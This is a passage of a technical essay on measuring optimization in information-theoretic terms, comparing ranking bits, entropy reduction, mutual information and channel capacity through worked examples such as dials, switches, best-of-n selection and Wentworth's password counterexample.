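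The blind counterpart has some practical advantages as a baseline. It doesn't require deciding what the world would be like without the optimizer, since the device stays in place and loses only its sight. It also rules out infinite scores, because any pair of state and action that occurs under the sighted policy has a positive chance of occurring under the blind one. And it makes the two counts agree again for the dial that always starts somewhere from 0 to 511. A blind turn has a 1 in 512 chance of landing on position 0, so the score is 9 bits, the same as the information.

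But the score now measures only what sensing contributes. A device that always forces a switch on is its own blind counterpart, so it scores zero. The blind counterpart can also be a poor blind policy. Suppose a keep-or-flip switch starts on nine times out of ten, and a controller with a perfect sensor flips it only when it starts off. The blind counterpart flips at random one time in ten, so the switch ends up on with probability 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. Never flipping would be a better blind policy, leaving the switch on with probability 0.9. The controller scores 0.29 bits against its blind counterpart but only 0.15 bits against the better policy.

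### Targets hit for certain

Suppose a policy always achieves an outcome in some target set G, and the blind counterpart does so with probability q(G). Sorting outcomes into hits and misses is another step that can't increase KL divergence. After sorting, the sighted policy hits with probability 1, and the divergence is log[1/q(G)]. It follows that

log[1/q(G)] ≤ I(X;A)

If G contains every outcome at least as good as some outcome y, the left side is y's ranking score, which is the lowest score the policy can get. So, measured against its blind counterpart, a policy can't guarantee more ranking bits than it has bits of information.

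The inequality also implies that if a controller with I bits of information always hits the target, its blind counterpart hits it with probability at least 2^−I. For example, a controller with 3 bits of information can't always hit a target that its blind counterpart would hit less than one time in eight.

The inequality compares the sighted policy with a blind counterpart that starts from the same distribution. In that comparison, the advantage in entropy reduction can exceed the controller's information. In Touchette's box of 1,024 cells, a controller with 1 bit of information reduced entropy by about 5 bits more than the best blind controller could from the same start. The ranking score stays within the limit. If the target is the two end cells, the sighted controller always puts the particle in one of them. The blind counterpart pushes the wrong way half the time, which can add many bits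 of entropy by letting the particle spread. But because it pushes the right way the other half, it still hits the target with probability 0.501, which gives a ranking score of 0.997 bits, just under the 1 bit of information.

A policy that hits the target with probability s instead of 1 needs at least

s log[s/q(G)] + (1 − s) log[(1 − s)/(1 − q(G))]

bits of information. For a target that the blind counterpart hits once in 1,024 tries, succeeding 99 percent of the time takes at least 9.82 bits, compared with 10 for certain success.

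### A bound on the mean score

Mean ranking bits are harder to bound, because the mean includes lucky outcomes far above anything the policy can guarantee. The derivation uses a formula by Monroe Donsker and S. R. S. Varadhan, which is also the basis of Russo and Zou's results. For any function f of the outcome, in nats,

D(p‖q) ≥ (mean of f under p) − ln(mean of e^f under q)

To prove it, multiply each q(y) by e^f(y) and rescale the results to add up to 1. The left side minus the right side is then the KL divergence of p from this new distribution, which is never negative.

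Now let f be λR, where R is the ranking score in nats and λ is a number between 0 and 1. Without optimization, the chance of scoring t nats or more is at most e^−t. This makes the mean of e^λR under q at most 1/(1 − λ). Write m for the policy's mean score. Then

λm + ln(1 − λ) ≤ D(p‖q)

The left side is largest when λ = 1 − 1/m, which is allowed if m is at least 1. Combining this with the earlier bound on D(p‖q) gives

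m − 1 − ln m ≤ D(p‖q) ≤ I(X;A)

with everything in nats. Means below 1 nat (1.44 bits) imply nothing, since a system can reach them without optimization. The table converts the bound into bits.

| Information | Highest possible mean score | Gain over 1.44 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.62 | 0.18 |
| 0.1 | 2.05 | 0.61 |
| 1 | 3.86 | 2.42 |
| 4 | 7.89 | 6.45 |
| 10 | 14.80 | 13.36 |

This bound allows one bit of information to raise the mean score by more than two bits, and a dial with very many positions shows that this can happen. Suppose a controller sees the exact position, picks a target position at random from a distribution of its choice that favors the top, and turns the dial there. The starting position is uniformly distributed, so the information is log N − H(Y), which is also the entropy reduction. With the right distribution and a large enough N, the mean score comes as close to the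 bound as desired.

Two controllers with 1 bit of information each can have different mean scores. One sees which half of the dial the position is in and always ends up at a random position in the better half. Its mean score is 2.44 bits, exactly 1 bit above the unoptimized mean. The other uses the skewed distribution that reaches the limit, and its mean score is 3.86 bits. It lands in the worse half 23 percent of the time, while the first never does, but it reaches the best 1 percent of positions 18 percent of the time, compared with 2 percent for the first. Both reduce entropy by 1 bit. The second has a higher mean because the rare outcomes at the very top have the highest ranking scores.

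As the controller's information increases, the ratio of gain to information approaches 1. The rule that one bit of information gives one bit of optimization is therefore roughly right for the mean score of a well-informed controller, but only as an upper limit, and it is badly wrong when the controller has little information.

### Weak sensors

The keep-or-flip switch is the simplest example of this. Suppose the switch is equally likely to start on or off, its owner wants it on, and the sensor is wrong 40 percent of the time. The sensor provides 0.029 bits of information, and entropy falls by the same amount. The chance that the switch ends up on rises from 50 to 60 percent, so mean ranking bits rise from 0.5 to 0.6. This gain of 0.1 bits is more than three times the information. If the sensor is wrong 49 percent of the time, the gain is 0.01 bits and the information is 0.00029 bits, a ratio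 of about 35.

At a sensor error rate of 18 percent, the gain and the information are both 0.32 bits. At lower error rates, the information exceeds the gain. A perfect sensor gives the controller 1 bit of information but raises the mean score by only half a bit, because the blind counterpart already gets the switch right half the time.

The ratio can be derived by writing the error rate as ½ − δ, where δ is the sensor's edge over guessing. The switch ends up on with probability ½ + δ, so the gain is δ. For small δ, the information is about 2.89 δ². Halving δ therefore halves the gain but cuts the information to a quarter, so the gain grows like the square root of the information.

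This is typical of weak dependence. The mean score is an average, so it changes linearly with the outcome probabilities. Mutual information varies smoothly and is lowest when action and state are independent, so a small departure from independence raises it in proportion to the square of the departure.

Russo and Zou turn this into a general limit. Suppose that, for each fixed action, the score has tails no heavier than those of a bell curve with standard deviation σ. A controller that uses I nats of information to choose its action can then raise the mean score by at most σ√(2I). The switch's score is always 0 or 1 bit, so σ can be set to ½. With the 40 percent sensor, the limit is 0.1003 bits, and the controller achieves 0.1.

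Mroueh (2024), in *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models*, derives the same square root for language models trained to earn a higher reward. The KL divergence of the trained model from the original takes the place of the information. If the original model's rewards have bell-curve tails, no training algorithm can beat the limit. Heavier tails add a term proportional to the divergence itself. Ranking scores have such tails, since without optimization they fall off only exponentially. Applied to them, Mroueh's formula gives a slightly looser but simpler version of the bound above:

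mean ranking bits ≤ 1.44 + 1.70 √I + I

with I in bits. The square root is the larger of the two information terms up to about 2.9 bits. A 2026 theorem about steering a system toward a target distribution has a similar correction term.

### Choosing the best of sixteen

Controllers often generate several candidates and keep the best. Suppose someone draws 16 candidates independently from a baseline with very many outcomes and no ties. The state X is the list of candidates, the action A is the chosen candidate's position in the list, and the outcome Y is the chosen candidate. The blind counterpart picks a position at random, so its outcome is an ordinary draw from the baseline.

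Each of the 16 candidates is equally likely to be the best, and the list determines which one is. The choice therefore carries log 16 = 4 bits of information about the list, as Russo and Zou calculate for this kind of selection. Touchette and Lloyd's theorem is almost no help here, because every fixed choice discards the other fifteen candidates and so greatly reduces entropy without any information about the list.

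To find the KL divergence, let u be the share of baseline outcomes that rank below the chosen one. For a random draw, u is uniform between 0 and 1. For the best of 16, its density is 16u¹⁵, because the other fifteen candidates must all rank lower. The divergence is the average logarithm of this density:

D(p‖q) = log 16 − (15/16) log e ≈ 2.65 bits

If the baseline is uniform, this is also how far the entropy of the chosen outcome falls below the maximum.

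The mean ranking score is higher than either figure. Mroueh's method for computing the divergence also gives the score, although the paper never mentions ranking bits. The method converts each reward into an exponentially distributed variable with mean 1, which is what a candidate's ranking score is in nats. The best of 16 therefore has the score of the largest of 16 such variables. Think of 16 light bulbs that each last an hour on average and don't age. The first fails after 1/16 of an hour on average, the next after another 1/15, and so on until the last has burned out. The mean score is

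1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/16 ≈ 3.38 nats ≈ 4.88 bits

This is 3.43 bits more than a random draw scores, so each bit of information has bought a little less than one ranking bit.

| Candidates | Information | KL divergence | Mean ranking bits | Gain over 1.44 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0.28 | 2.16 | 0.72 |
| 16 | 4 | 2.65 | 4.88 | 3.43 |
| 1,024 | 10 | 8.56 | 10.83 | 9.39 |

With 16 candidates, 1.35 of the 4 bits of information concern the rejected candidates and cannot be seen in the outcome. If the selector picks an outcome, the other fifteen candidates must all be worse, whereas some may be better if the blind counterpart picks the same outcome. Someone who saw the whole list could use this difference to tell the two policies apart, but someone who saw only the outcome could not. An observer who knew only the mean score of 4.88 bits could conclude from the general bound that the selector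 has at least 1.68 bits of information.

Engineers use this method on language models and call it best-of-n sampling. The model writes n answers and a scoring program picks one. Many papers state that the KL divergence from the original model equals ln n − (n − 1)/n nats, the same formula as above. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, show that the formula gives only an upper limit. It is accurate when every outcome is so unlikely that the same one rarely appears twice among the n. In their counterexample, there are two equally likely outcomes, one better than the other. When n is large, selection almost always produces the better one, but the divergence never exceeds 1 bit, while the formula grows without limit.

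In this two-outcome case the counts nearly agree again. With 16 candidates and ties broken at random, the choice carries 1.05 bits of information, and both the divergence and the mean ranking score are very close to 1 bit. About half the candidates are equally good, so knowing which one the selector took reveals little about the list. If the selector instead always takes the first good candidate, the outcomes are no better, but the information rises to almost 2 bits because the choice also reveals that all the earlier candidates were bad.

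Selection can also use a small amount of information and stay far below the square-root limit. Suppose the outcomes are untied again and the selector rejects only the worst of 16 candidates, then picks one of the rest at random. This takes log(16/15) = 0.093 bits of information and raises the mean score by 0.090 bits, although the general bound would allow 0.58. The selector uses its information to avoid outcomes that random choice would seldom pick, without favoring the best ones.

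A selector can use information about the candidates and gain nothing. Russo and Zou describe an analyst who chooses which result to report based on the value of another. Suppose a selector uses the quality of the first candidate to pick one of the other fifteen, with each equally likely. The choice carries log 15 = 3.91 bits of information about the list, but the first candidate's quality doesn't predict the quality of the others, so the outcome is still a draw from the baseline and the mean score stays at 1.44 bits.

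## Cases where the two counts disagree

The 1,024-position dial gave 10 bits on every count because its starting position was completely random, no single action could reduce its entropy, and the controller always reached the outcome its owner liked best. When one of these conditions fails, the counts can differ widely. The table compares four cases, giving ranking bits first by a plain count of outcomes and then against the blind counterpart.

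| Case | Ranking bits | Against blind counterpart | Entropy reduction | Blind maximum | Information |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One action sends all 1,024 states to the best | 10 | 0 | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| A known puzzle with 2³⁰ move sequences | 30 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| From a known bad state to a random one of the best 16 | 7.23 | 1.23 | −4 | 0 | 0 |
| A 50-bit password that guards a million-bit message | 1,000,000 | 50 | 0 | 0 | 50 |

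### A reset that needs no information

Suppose the dial is equally likely to start at any of its 1,024 positions, and the controller has a reset button that sends it from any position to 0, the owner's favorite. Pressing the button removes 10 bits of entropy and scores 10 ranking bits. The controller presses it every time without looking at the dial, so I(X;A) is zero. The control theorem still holds, because the blind maximum B is 10 bits.

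Touchette and Lloyd point out in their 2004 paper that an action sending both values of a bit to 0 would need no information, and they give this as the reason their bound needs a term for blind control. *Proof Explained* works through a version with five-bit strings, in which one action turns every string into 00000 and all the others leave the string unchanged. It also considers a system in which every string becomes 00000 whatever the action. Someone who watched only the strings might think the policy caused this, although the policy has no effect.

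B is the same for the system with a button and the system that resets itself, so the control theorem doesn't distinguish them. Ranking bits do if the baseline is the system left alone. Pressing the button then scores 10 bits, while a controller attached to a self-resetting dial scores 0. If the baseline is the blind counterpart, both score 0, since neither controller uses its observations.

The controller may still need information about the panel or about what the owner wants. Suppose the panel has 1,024 unlabeled buttons, only one of which resets the dial. A controller that presses the right one at the first attempt has 10 bits of information about the panel. If each button instead sends the dial to a different position, the controller needs 10 bits of information about what the owner wants. I(X;A) includes neither kind of information because it measures only information about the dial's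 starting position.

Whether B is 10 bits also depends on what counts as part of the system. A physical reset has to put the old position somewhere, perhaps by swapping it with the contents of a blank ten-bit register. As with the switch and its spare bit, if the register counts as part of the system, the entropy reduction is zero and so is B, but the owner still counts 10 ranking bits. A second press with the same register would bring the old position back, so the device needs a fresh blank register for each reset.

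### A puzzle solved by computation

A puzzle takes thirty moves, each left or right. Every sequence of moves produces a different final arrangement, and only one of the 2³⁰ (about a billion) arrangements is the solution. The puzzle always starts the same way, and its complete rules are on the box. A computer works out the correct sequence and plays it.

The solution is the best of 2³⁰ outcomes, so it scores 30 ranking bits. The starting arrangement is certain, so H(X) is zero, and H(Y) is also zero because the computer always succeeds. Entropy doesn't fall, and B is zero because a puzzle with only one starting arrangement has no entropy to remove. Mutual information can't exceed H(X), so it is zero too. In control theory's terms, the computer follows a blind policy because it plays the same thirty moves every time.

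Leaving the puzzle alone would never solve it, so the score against that baseline is infinite. The 30 bits come from comparing the computer with random play. Yudkowsky allows for this kind of comparison in *Measuring Optimization Power*, which suggests judging a plan by how improbably high its expected utility is among all possible plans.

Commenters on that post disagreed about whether a solved problem still requires optimization. Yudkowsky had written that one mind may be unable to solve a problem that another can solve with a short program, "like water running downhill". A commenter replied that a program had recently been written that plays provably correct checkers, so by this argument playing checkers must take no optimization power. Others objected that producing a solution can take optimization even if the solution is already known. The disagreement comes down to the baseline, because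 perfect play scores highly against random moves but zero against a baseline that includes the program.

The score also doesn't show when the work was done. If the computer prints the thirty moves on a card, anyone who follows the card scores 30 bits each time. Yudkowsky similarly points out that the programmers of the chess computer Deep Blue may count their work as a single act of optimization, but the machine has to optimize every game separately.

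If the puzzle varies, the computer's moves carry information again. Suppose a shop stocks 2³⁰ versions, each with a different solution, and someone hands the computer a randomly chosen version, X, with its rules. Solving a puzzle clears the board, and a failed attempt leaves it as it was. H(X) is 30 bits, and the computer's moves reveal which version it received, so I(X;A) is also 30 bits. The board always ends up clear, so entropy falls by 30 bits. Any fixed sequence of moves clears only one version and leaves the others distinct, so B is zero. The blind counterpart has a 1 in 2³⁰ chance of success, so the ranking score is 30 bits. All the counts agree, although the computer reads the rules and calculates its moves as before.

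If the shop stocks only eight versions, the information is 3 bits. The score against the blind counterpart, which plays one of the eight solutions at random, is also 3 bits. Against random play the score is still 30 bits. The other 27 bits come from choosing among eight working solutions instead of a billion possible sequences. The computer can work out all eight solutions in advance, and needs to observe the version only to pick the right one.

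Reasoning can't increase mutual information. The moves depend on the version only through what the computer reads, so by the data processing inequality they can't carry more information about the version than the reading does. A machine that reads a serial number and looks up the solution in a table has the same 30 bits of mutual information as one that computes the solution.

A player without the rules could still solve a randomly chosen version by trial and error, which takes about half a billion attempts on average. Each failure is so likely that observing it gives the player almost no information, and all the answers together supply only 30 bits by the time the player has identified the version. A page of rules can supply the same 30 bits at once, in a form that takes calculation to use. Mutual information is the same for both players, so the difference in effort has to be measured in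 another unit, such as time or number of steps.

Harwood and colleagues avoid the count of zero by treating the rules as uncertain, even if the state is fully known. They ask how much information about the world someone could extract from an optimal policy, and don't specify how the policy is built or was found. As in the shop example, the amount depends on the range of possibilities. If only one set of rules were possible, an optimal policy would provide no information about the rules.

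### Success with rising entropy

Now suppose the dial is known to be at 1,023, its worst position, and the controller can turn it any number of steps. The controller picks one of the 16 best positions at random and turns the dial there. Entropy rises from 0 to 4 bits. The mean ranking score is

10 − (log 1 + log 2 + … + log 16)/16 ≈ 7.23 bits

Even the worst of the 16 positions scores 6 bits. Turning only rearranges the positions, so B is zero. The information is also zero because the start is certain.

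The counts have opposite signs because they compare the final state with different things. Entropy reduction compares it with the starting state, which has zero entropy if the position is known, however bad that position is. Ranking bits compare it with a baseline, here a plain count of positions. If the dial had instead started at a random position and a controller with a perfect sensor had moved it to a random one of the best 16, the controller would have used 6 bits of information to reduce entropy by 6 bits. The mean ranking score would still have been 7.23 bits, because the distribution of outcomes would have been the same.

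The exact equation behind the control theorem explains the rise, because it subtracts the information that the action still gives about the final state. Here that is 4 bits, since the final position shows which turn the controller chose, and no other term offsets it. The equation subtracts nothing for a random choice if the final state gives no information about the action. In Touchette and Lloyd's example, a switch is equally likely to be on or off, and it is no more random after a controller tosses a coin to decide whether to flip it.

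This controller could have gone to position 0 every time, which would have scored 10 bits and left the entropy at zero. If the owner cares about the differences among the top 16, the random choice loses 2.77 bits on average. If the owner likes all 16 equally, each scores exactly 6 bits and the random choice loses nothing. Randomness may even be the purpose. Someone who replaces the factory password on a new router is changing a password everybody knows to one that should be hard to guess, and any of many strong passwords will do.

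The 4 bits can also count in the controller's favor. Earlier in the 2004 paper, Touchette and Lloyd measure how well a controller determines the final state from a given start x by the mutual information I(Y;A|x). This is how many bits of accuracy the choice of action gives in fixing the outcome. In this example, it is the same 4 bits that the entropy equation subtracts. If the controller chose its turn according to the owner's request instead of at random, the dial's position would reveal 4 bits about the request.

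### Counting the goals a controller can carry out

This suggests measuring optimization by the range of requests a controller could carry out. In 2023, John Wentworth, a researcher on the theory of agency, used such a measure to ask how much additional optimization a system can gain from each bit it observes.

In his definition, the controller receives a random goal G, independent of the state X. It observes X, or part of it, and chooses an action A that depends on both the goal and the observation. The number of bits of optimization is the most that someone could learn about the goal by looking only at the outcome:

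C = max I(G;Y)

The maximum is over all ways of choosing actions, and the goal is a string of fair coin tosses, as long as necessary. In communication theory, the capacity of a noisy channel is the most information that can get through it. Wentworth's measure is the capacity of a channel from goals to outcomes. The goal is the message, the action is the transmitted signal, and the state is the noise.

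In his first example, the state, action and outcome are one bit each. The outcome is the exclusive or (XOR) of the state and action, so it is 0 if they are equal and 1 if they differ, as with the keep-or-flip switch. If the state is a fair coin toss that the controller can't see, the outcome is a fair coin toss whatever the controller does, so the capacity is zero. A controller that sees the state can copy it to produce 0 or take the opposite value to produce 1. The outcome then carries one bit of information about the goal, so one bit of observation has added one bit of capacity.

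The action alone doesn't reveal the outcome in this example. A sighted controller whose goal is 0 half the time takes each action equally often for each goal, so I(Y;A) is zero. The goal determines a policy, such as "copy the state" or "take the opposite", and the policy determines the outcome. Wentworth therefore replaced the goal with the policy and maximized the mutual information between policy and outcome. According to Jafar's *Capacity with Causal and Non-Causal Side Information*, Claude Shannon used this method to calculate the capacity of a channel when the transmitter has access to the channel's current state.

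Researchers studying artificial agents had already used channel capacity to measure control. *Empowerment* (2013) defines an agent's empowerment as the capacity of the channel from its actions to what its own sensors register later. An agent whose actions make no difference has zero bits of empowerment, and one that can bring about any of N distinguishable states has log₂ N bits. *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* (2026) describes empowerment as a measure of possibility rather than actual reward. The agent need not use the options it has. The distribution of actions that achieves the capacity is used to calculate it, and generally differs from what the agent does.

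Capacity therefore differs from ranking bits in the first three cases. A controller with a reset button and no view of the dial can only press or not press, so its capacity is 0.99 bits, though pressing scores 10 ranking bits. With a separate button for each of the 1,024 positions, its capacity would be 10 bits. The known puzzle has a capacity of 30 bits, since a player can bring about any of the 2³⁰ final arrangements, including the losing ones. The dial has a capacity of 10 bits from its known bad position. Capacity doesn't depend on the owner's preferences, so a controller that reliably does the opposite of what its owner asks has full capacity.

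*Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (2026) compares capacity with the entropy of a person's possible goals, measuring both in bits over the same period. Someone who is equally likely to want any position of the dial has a goal entropy of 10 bits. The single reset button achieves one of those goals perfectly and none of the others. A commenter under *Measuring Optimization Power* similarly wanted to take the domain into account, which may range from fair roulette, where players can't influence the result, through blackjack to chess. In these terms, a roulette player has zero capacity over where the ball lands.

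The count also depends on who knows the state. *Why collective behaviours self-organise to criticality* (2024) distinguishes context-free empowerment, which averages over the states before calculating a capacity, from context-dependent empowerment, which calculates a capacity for each state and then averages. The second in effect assumes that both the controller and the observer know the state, whereas in Wentworth's measure only the controller knows it.

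Suppose a switch is jammed in the "on" position half the time and obeys the controller otherwise. Its capacity is 0 when jammed and 1 bit when free, so its context-dependent empowerment is half a bit. By Wentworth's measure it is 0.32 bits, because an observer who sees "on" can't tell whether the controller chose it or the switch was jammed. Letting the controller see when the switch is jammed doesn't raise this figure, since its action makes no difference then. Jafar gives a similar example of a transmitter that is connected to its channel only some of the time. Learning from moment to moment whether it is connected doesn't increase its capacity.

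### The conjecture and the password

An observed bit adds one bit of capacity in the XOR example and none for the jammed switch. Wentworth conjectured that observing n bits could never add more than n bits of capacity. His conjecture closely resembles the control theorem, with capacity in place of entropy reduction.

Yair Halberstadt, a commenter, proposed a counterexample in which the channel deletes either all the zeros or all the ones in a message. A sender who doesn't know which could send a number n as n ones followed by n zeros. This takes far more symbols than writing n in binary, so knowing which symbol survives seemed to help a great deal. Alex Mennen refuted this by pointing out that if the channel carries at most N symbols, the sender can send n ones and N − n zeros, and the receiver can work out n from whichever symbols survive. A sender who knows which symbol survives can't do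 better, because the receiver still sees only a count between 0 and N.

In a corrected version of the example, observing one bit roughly doubles the capacity. The action is a many-bit number, and the state is a fair coin toss that determines whether even or odd numbers get through. Any other number comes out as 0. A sender who sees the toss can always choose a number that gets through and loses only one bit of each message, while a sender who doesn't see it loses half the messages.

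Jafar had presented nearly the same counterexample in 2005, eighteen years before Wentworth proposed the conjecture. He used it to prove that the gain from one bit of information at the transmitter has no upper limit. His channel has 2N inputs, half even and half odd, and its state determines which half gets through and which comes out as an erasure mark. The capacity is log(N + 1) bits if the transmitter knows the state and ½ log N + ½ bits if it doesn't. With about two million inputs, the capacities are 20 and 10.5 bits.

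Wentworth's own refutation is more dramatic. A random 50-bit password guards a channel for messages a million bits long. The action consists of a guess at the password and a message. If the guess is right, the message appears as the outcome, and otherwise the outcome is 0. (In what follows, a wrong guess leaves the display blank, which keeps failure distinct from every message.) A controller that doesn't know the password gets through once in 2⁵⁰ tries, so its capacity is

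1,000,000 × 2⁻⁵⁰ ≈ 0.0000000009 bits

A controller that knows the password has a capacity of a million bits. Each observed bit has added an average of 20,000 bits of capacity, instead of at most one.

If the controller knows k bits of the password, it has to guess the other 50 − k, and its capacity is 1,000,000 × 2^−(50−k) bits. Each additional bit it knows doubles that capacity, so most of the gain comes from the last few bits.

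| Password bits known | Capacity in bits |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0000000009 |
| 30 | 0.95 |
| 40 | 977 |
| 49 | 500,000 |
| 50 | 1,000,000 |

The first thirty bits together add less than one bit of capacity, and the last adds half a million.

After the refutation, Wentworth asked whether the gain might still have a limit that depends on the capacity without observation. A limit does follow from another of Jafar's theorems, although one commenter saw no reason to expect one. Under that theorem, giving the receiver n bits of information adds at most n bits of capacity. The receiver can use those bits only to interpret an outcome that has already happened, while a sender can use them to influence the outcome.

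Suppose the controller observes n uniformly random bits. For each value of these bits, there is some capacity that the channel would have if everyone knew the value. Let K be the largest of these capacities. A sighted controller can't exceed K, because telling the observer the value as well could only help. A blind controller can bet on the value that gives K and act as if it were true. The bet succeeds with probability 2⁻ⁿ, so an observer who knew the true value would learn at least 2⁻ⁿK bits about the goal. Taking that knowledge away costs at most n bits. Therefore

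blind capacity ≥ 2⁻ⁿK − n

sighted capacity ≤ 2ⁿ (blind capacity + n)

One observed bit can thus at most double the capacity and add two bits. The XOR example, where capacity rises from 0 to 1, and Jafar's channel both fall within this limit. For 50 observed bits, the limit is too high to matter in practice.

It also matters when the controller gets its information. In Jafar's channel the state is drawn afresh for each use, so a transmitter that learns every past state but not the present one gains nothing. Similarly, if the lock changed its password at random after every attempt, a complete list of the old passwords would not help open it.

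### One wanted message

Capacity measures what the controller could do for many possible goals, while the other counts apply to a particular goal. Suppose the owner wants one specific message on the display and is indifferent between all the others. The controller knows the password and enters it with that message.

The success is worth a million ranking bits if we count all possible messages. The blind counterpart enters the same message with a random password and succeeds with probability 2⁻⁵⁰, so the score against that baseline is only 50 bits. The action reveals the password, so I(X;A) is also 50 bits. The data processing inequality implies that the guaranteed score against the blind counterpart cannot exceed I(X;A), and here the two are equal.

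The success hardly shows in the entropy figures. Suppose the system consists of the password and the display, which starts blank. The password is as uncertain afterward as before, and the display is certain both times, so the entropy is 50 bits at the start and at the end. Any fixed action preserves the differences between passwords, so B is zero, and the control theorem gives only 0 ≤ 50. With the blind counterpart, the display stays blank except about once in 10¹⁵ tries, which adds only 5 × 10⁻¹⁴ bits of entropy. A display that is almost certain to stay blank therefore has almost as little entropy as one that is certain to show a million chosen bits.

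The plain count is so much higher than the information because the owner supplied the message, so the controller had to find out the password but only copy the message. If the owner instead draws the message at random and tells it to the controller, the action carries 1,000,050 bits of information about the password and the message together. A counterpart that knew neither would produce the wanted message with probability 2^−1,000,050, so the ranking score against it is also 1,000,050 bits. The two counts agree once both include the goal in what the controller has to know.

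The million-bit gain in capacity is therefore compatible with the limit on ranking bits. The controller already has a million bits specifying what to write, from its owner or its own preferences, and knowing the password lets those bits affect the outcome.

### Whether the world contains such locks

The commenter dr_s accepted the counterexample but thought it felt like a cheat, because it depends on a system in which an action can hold a huge amount of information and a small key releases all of it. Real locks work this way, but the world as a whole doesn't seem to. If it did, tiny formulas or gestures could produce enormous results, as in magic. dr_s therefore suggested that the conjecture might hold for systems that share some general property of closed physical systems.

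Another commenter answered that a little knowledge often has large effects. Knowing Maxwell's equations makes electronics possible, and knowing the right catalyst for the Haber process, which makes ammonia from nitrogen and hydrogen, lets people produce huge amounts of fertilizer and explosives. According to dr_s, this is knowledge of the world's laws, whereas the conjecture concerns knowledge of its state. A chemist who runs the Haber process also has to know that a tank contains the right gas at the right purity, and the amount of this kind of knowledge needed grows roughly in proportion to the output.

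Wentworth replied that one could look for a limit on the mutual information between the policy and the whole world, including the agent, similar to Rolf Landauer's argument that erasing information takes a minimum amount of energy. A password might then give great power over one part of the world but not over the whole. But he didn't see how to make such a limit informative, because the policy is part of the world, so its mutual information with the world is just its own entropy.

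Later dr_s tried to disprove the counterexample for a world whose laws are reversible, as the microscopic laws of physics are. The world is a long tape of bits, and its laws are a fixed series of operations that rearrange the bits without losing information. The attempt failed because a lock is easy to build. Three operations, each of which swaps two bits if a third is 1, can compare two bits and swap two others if the first two match. They use up two more bits that must start in known states, much as the reset used up its blank register. A different basic operation does the same in one step, without using up any bits.

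A commenter on this model objected that the key is useless without background knowledge. The login details of the richest player in an online game may amount to only 40 bits, but they are valuable only to someone who knows how the game works. On the tape, the controller likewise has to know which operations the laws perform and where. With the one-step operation, each swapped bit requires four addresses. If the tape has 2³⁰ positions, each address takes 30 bits, so a step-by-step description of a lock that releases a million bits takes 120 million bits. But if the million bits are next to one another, a short rule covers them all, and the description shrinks to about 140 bits. Because regular laws can be compressed this way, dr_s doubted that the knowledge a controller needs must always exceed the optimization it achieves. dr_s concluded that even in a reversible world, one observed bit can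 unlock any amount of optimization, provided the world is already arranged to allow it.

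## Control bounds that include a goal

Touchette and Lloyd's theorem contains no goal, so it can be used to show that a controller has information whether or not the outcome is what the owner wants. One way to add a goal is to write it as a probability distribution g over outcomes. An owner who wants a switch on gives "on" a probability of 1, and a lottery operator gives every number the same probability.

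### From utilities to probabilities

Wentworth (2021), in *Utility Maximization = Description Length Minimization*, showed that any utility function over finitely many outcomes corresponds to such a distribution. In the argument, a sender who expects outcomes to occur with frequencies g can design a code that uses log[1/g(y)] bits for outcome y. If the sender expects a house on a building site, the code uses short strings for states with a house and long ones for states with piles of lumber, so building the house shortens the description of the site.

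To turn a utility function u into a distribution, choose a positive number α and let

g(y) = 2^(αu(y)) / Z

where Z is the sum of 2^(αu(y)) over all outcomes, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. The code length for y is then log Z − αu(y). If a policy produces outcomes with distribution p, the average code length, called the cross-entropy of p relative to g, is

−Σ p(y) log g(y) = log Z − α E_p[u]

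Z and α don't depend on the policy, so whatever maximizes expected utility also minimizes cross-entropy. The cross-entropy splits into two parts that are never negative:

−Σ p(y) log g(y) = H(Y) + D(p‖g)

The first part is the final entropy, the quantity that Touchette and Lloyd's controller tries to lower. The second is the KL divergence of the outcomes from the goal. (The post reverses the order of the two distributions, as a reviewer on its comment page suspected.)

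Suppose three outcomes have utilities 0, 1 and 2. With α = 1, the goal distribution gives them probabilities of 1/7, 2/7 and 4/7.

| Policy | Expected utility | H(Y) | D(p‖g) | Cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always the best outcome | 2 | 0 | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| Same frequencies as g | 1.43 | 1.38 | 0 | 1.38 |
| All three equally often | 1 | 1.58 | 0.22 | 1.81 |
| Always the worst outcome | 0 | 0 | 2.81 | 2.81 |

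Only the sum of entropy and KL divergence ranks all four policies by expected utility. Entropy alone doesn't distinguish the first policy from the last. KL divergence alone does, but it ranks the first policy below both random ones, because a policy that always succeeds is more predictable than g.

The KL term also depends on α, which the owner's preferences don't determine. With α = 2, the goal becomes 1/21, 4/21 and 16/21. Always achieving the best outcome now has a divergence of 0.39 bits and choosing at random has 0.81, which reverses their order. Ranking policies by cross-entropy gives the same order for every α.

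*Information, Utility & Bounded Rationality* (Ortega and Braun, 2011) offers a way to interpret α. It measures the resources a decision-maker uses to choose an action as information, and derives from axioms a trade-off between this information and expected utility. If the information is measured by the KL divergence from a uniform default, and each bit subtracts 1/α units of utility, then g is exactly the distribution that maximizes expected utility minus this penalty. When α is large, each bit subtracts little, so g is concentrated on the best outcome.

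Wentworth also makes the KL term agree with utility by enlarging the system until its entropy is the same under every policy. For example, a device might either bring about the best of the three outcomes or let a three-sided die decide. If the device rolls the die in both cases and the final state includes the result, the entropy is log 3 under either policy. If the goal also treats all results of the die as equally good, the divergence is 0.81 bits for bringing about the best outcome and 1.81 bits for letting the die decide, which is the right order. As with the switch and its spare bit, the answer depends on which variables belong to the system.

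### What a distribution adds to an ordering

An ordering of outcomes doesn't determine g. A goal that gives three outcomes probabilities of 10, 44 and 46 percent ranks them in the same order as one that gives them 30, 31 and 39 percent. But under the first goal, cross-entropy is lower for a policy that always achieves the middle outcome than for one that tosses a coin between the worst and the best, while under the second it is lower for the coin toss. To write down g, the owner has to say how much better one outcome is than another, as with a utility function, and also choose α.

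A commenter under Wentworth's post asked how this could work for unbounded utilities, since a description can't be shorter than zero bits but there might always be a better outcome. If utility grows with the number of paperclips and that number has no maximum, the sum Z is infinite and the weights can't be normalized into a probability distribution. Wentworth proposed keeping the unnormalized weights and comparing code lengths with each other rather than with zero. Every outcome then needs infinitely many bits, but each additional paperclip still saves α bits.

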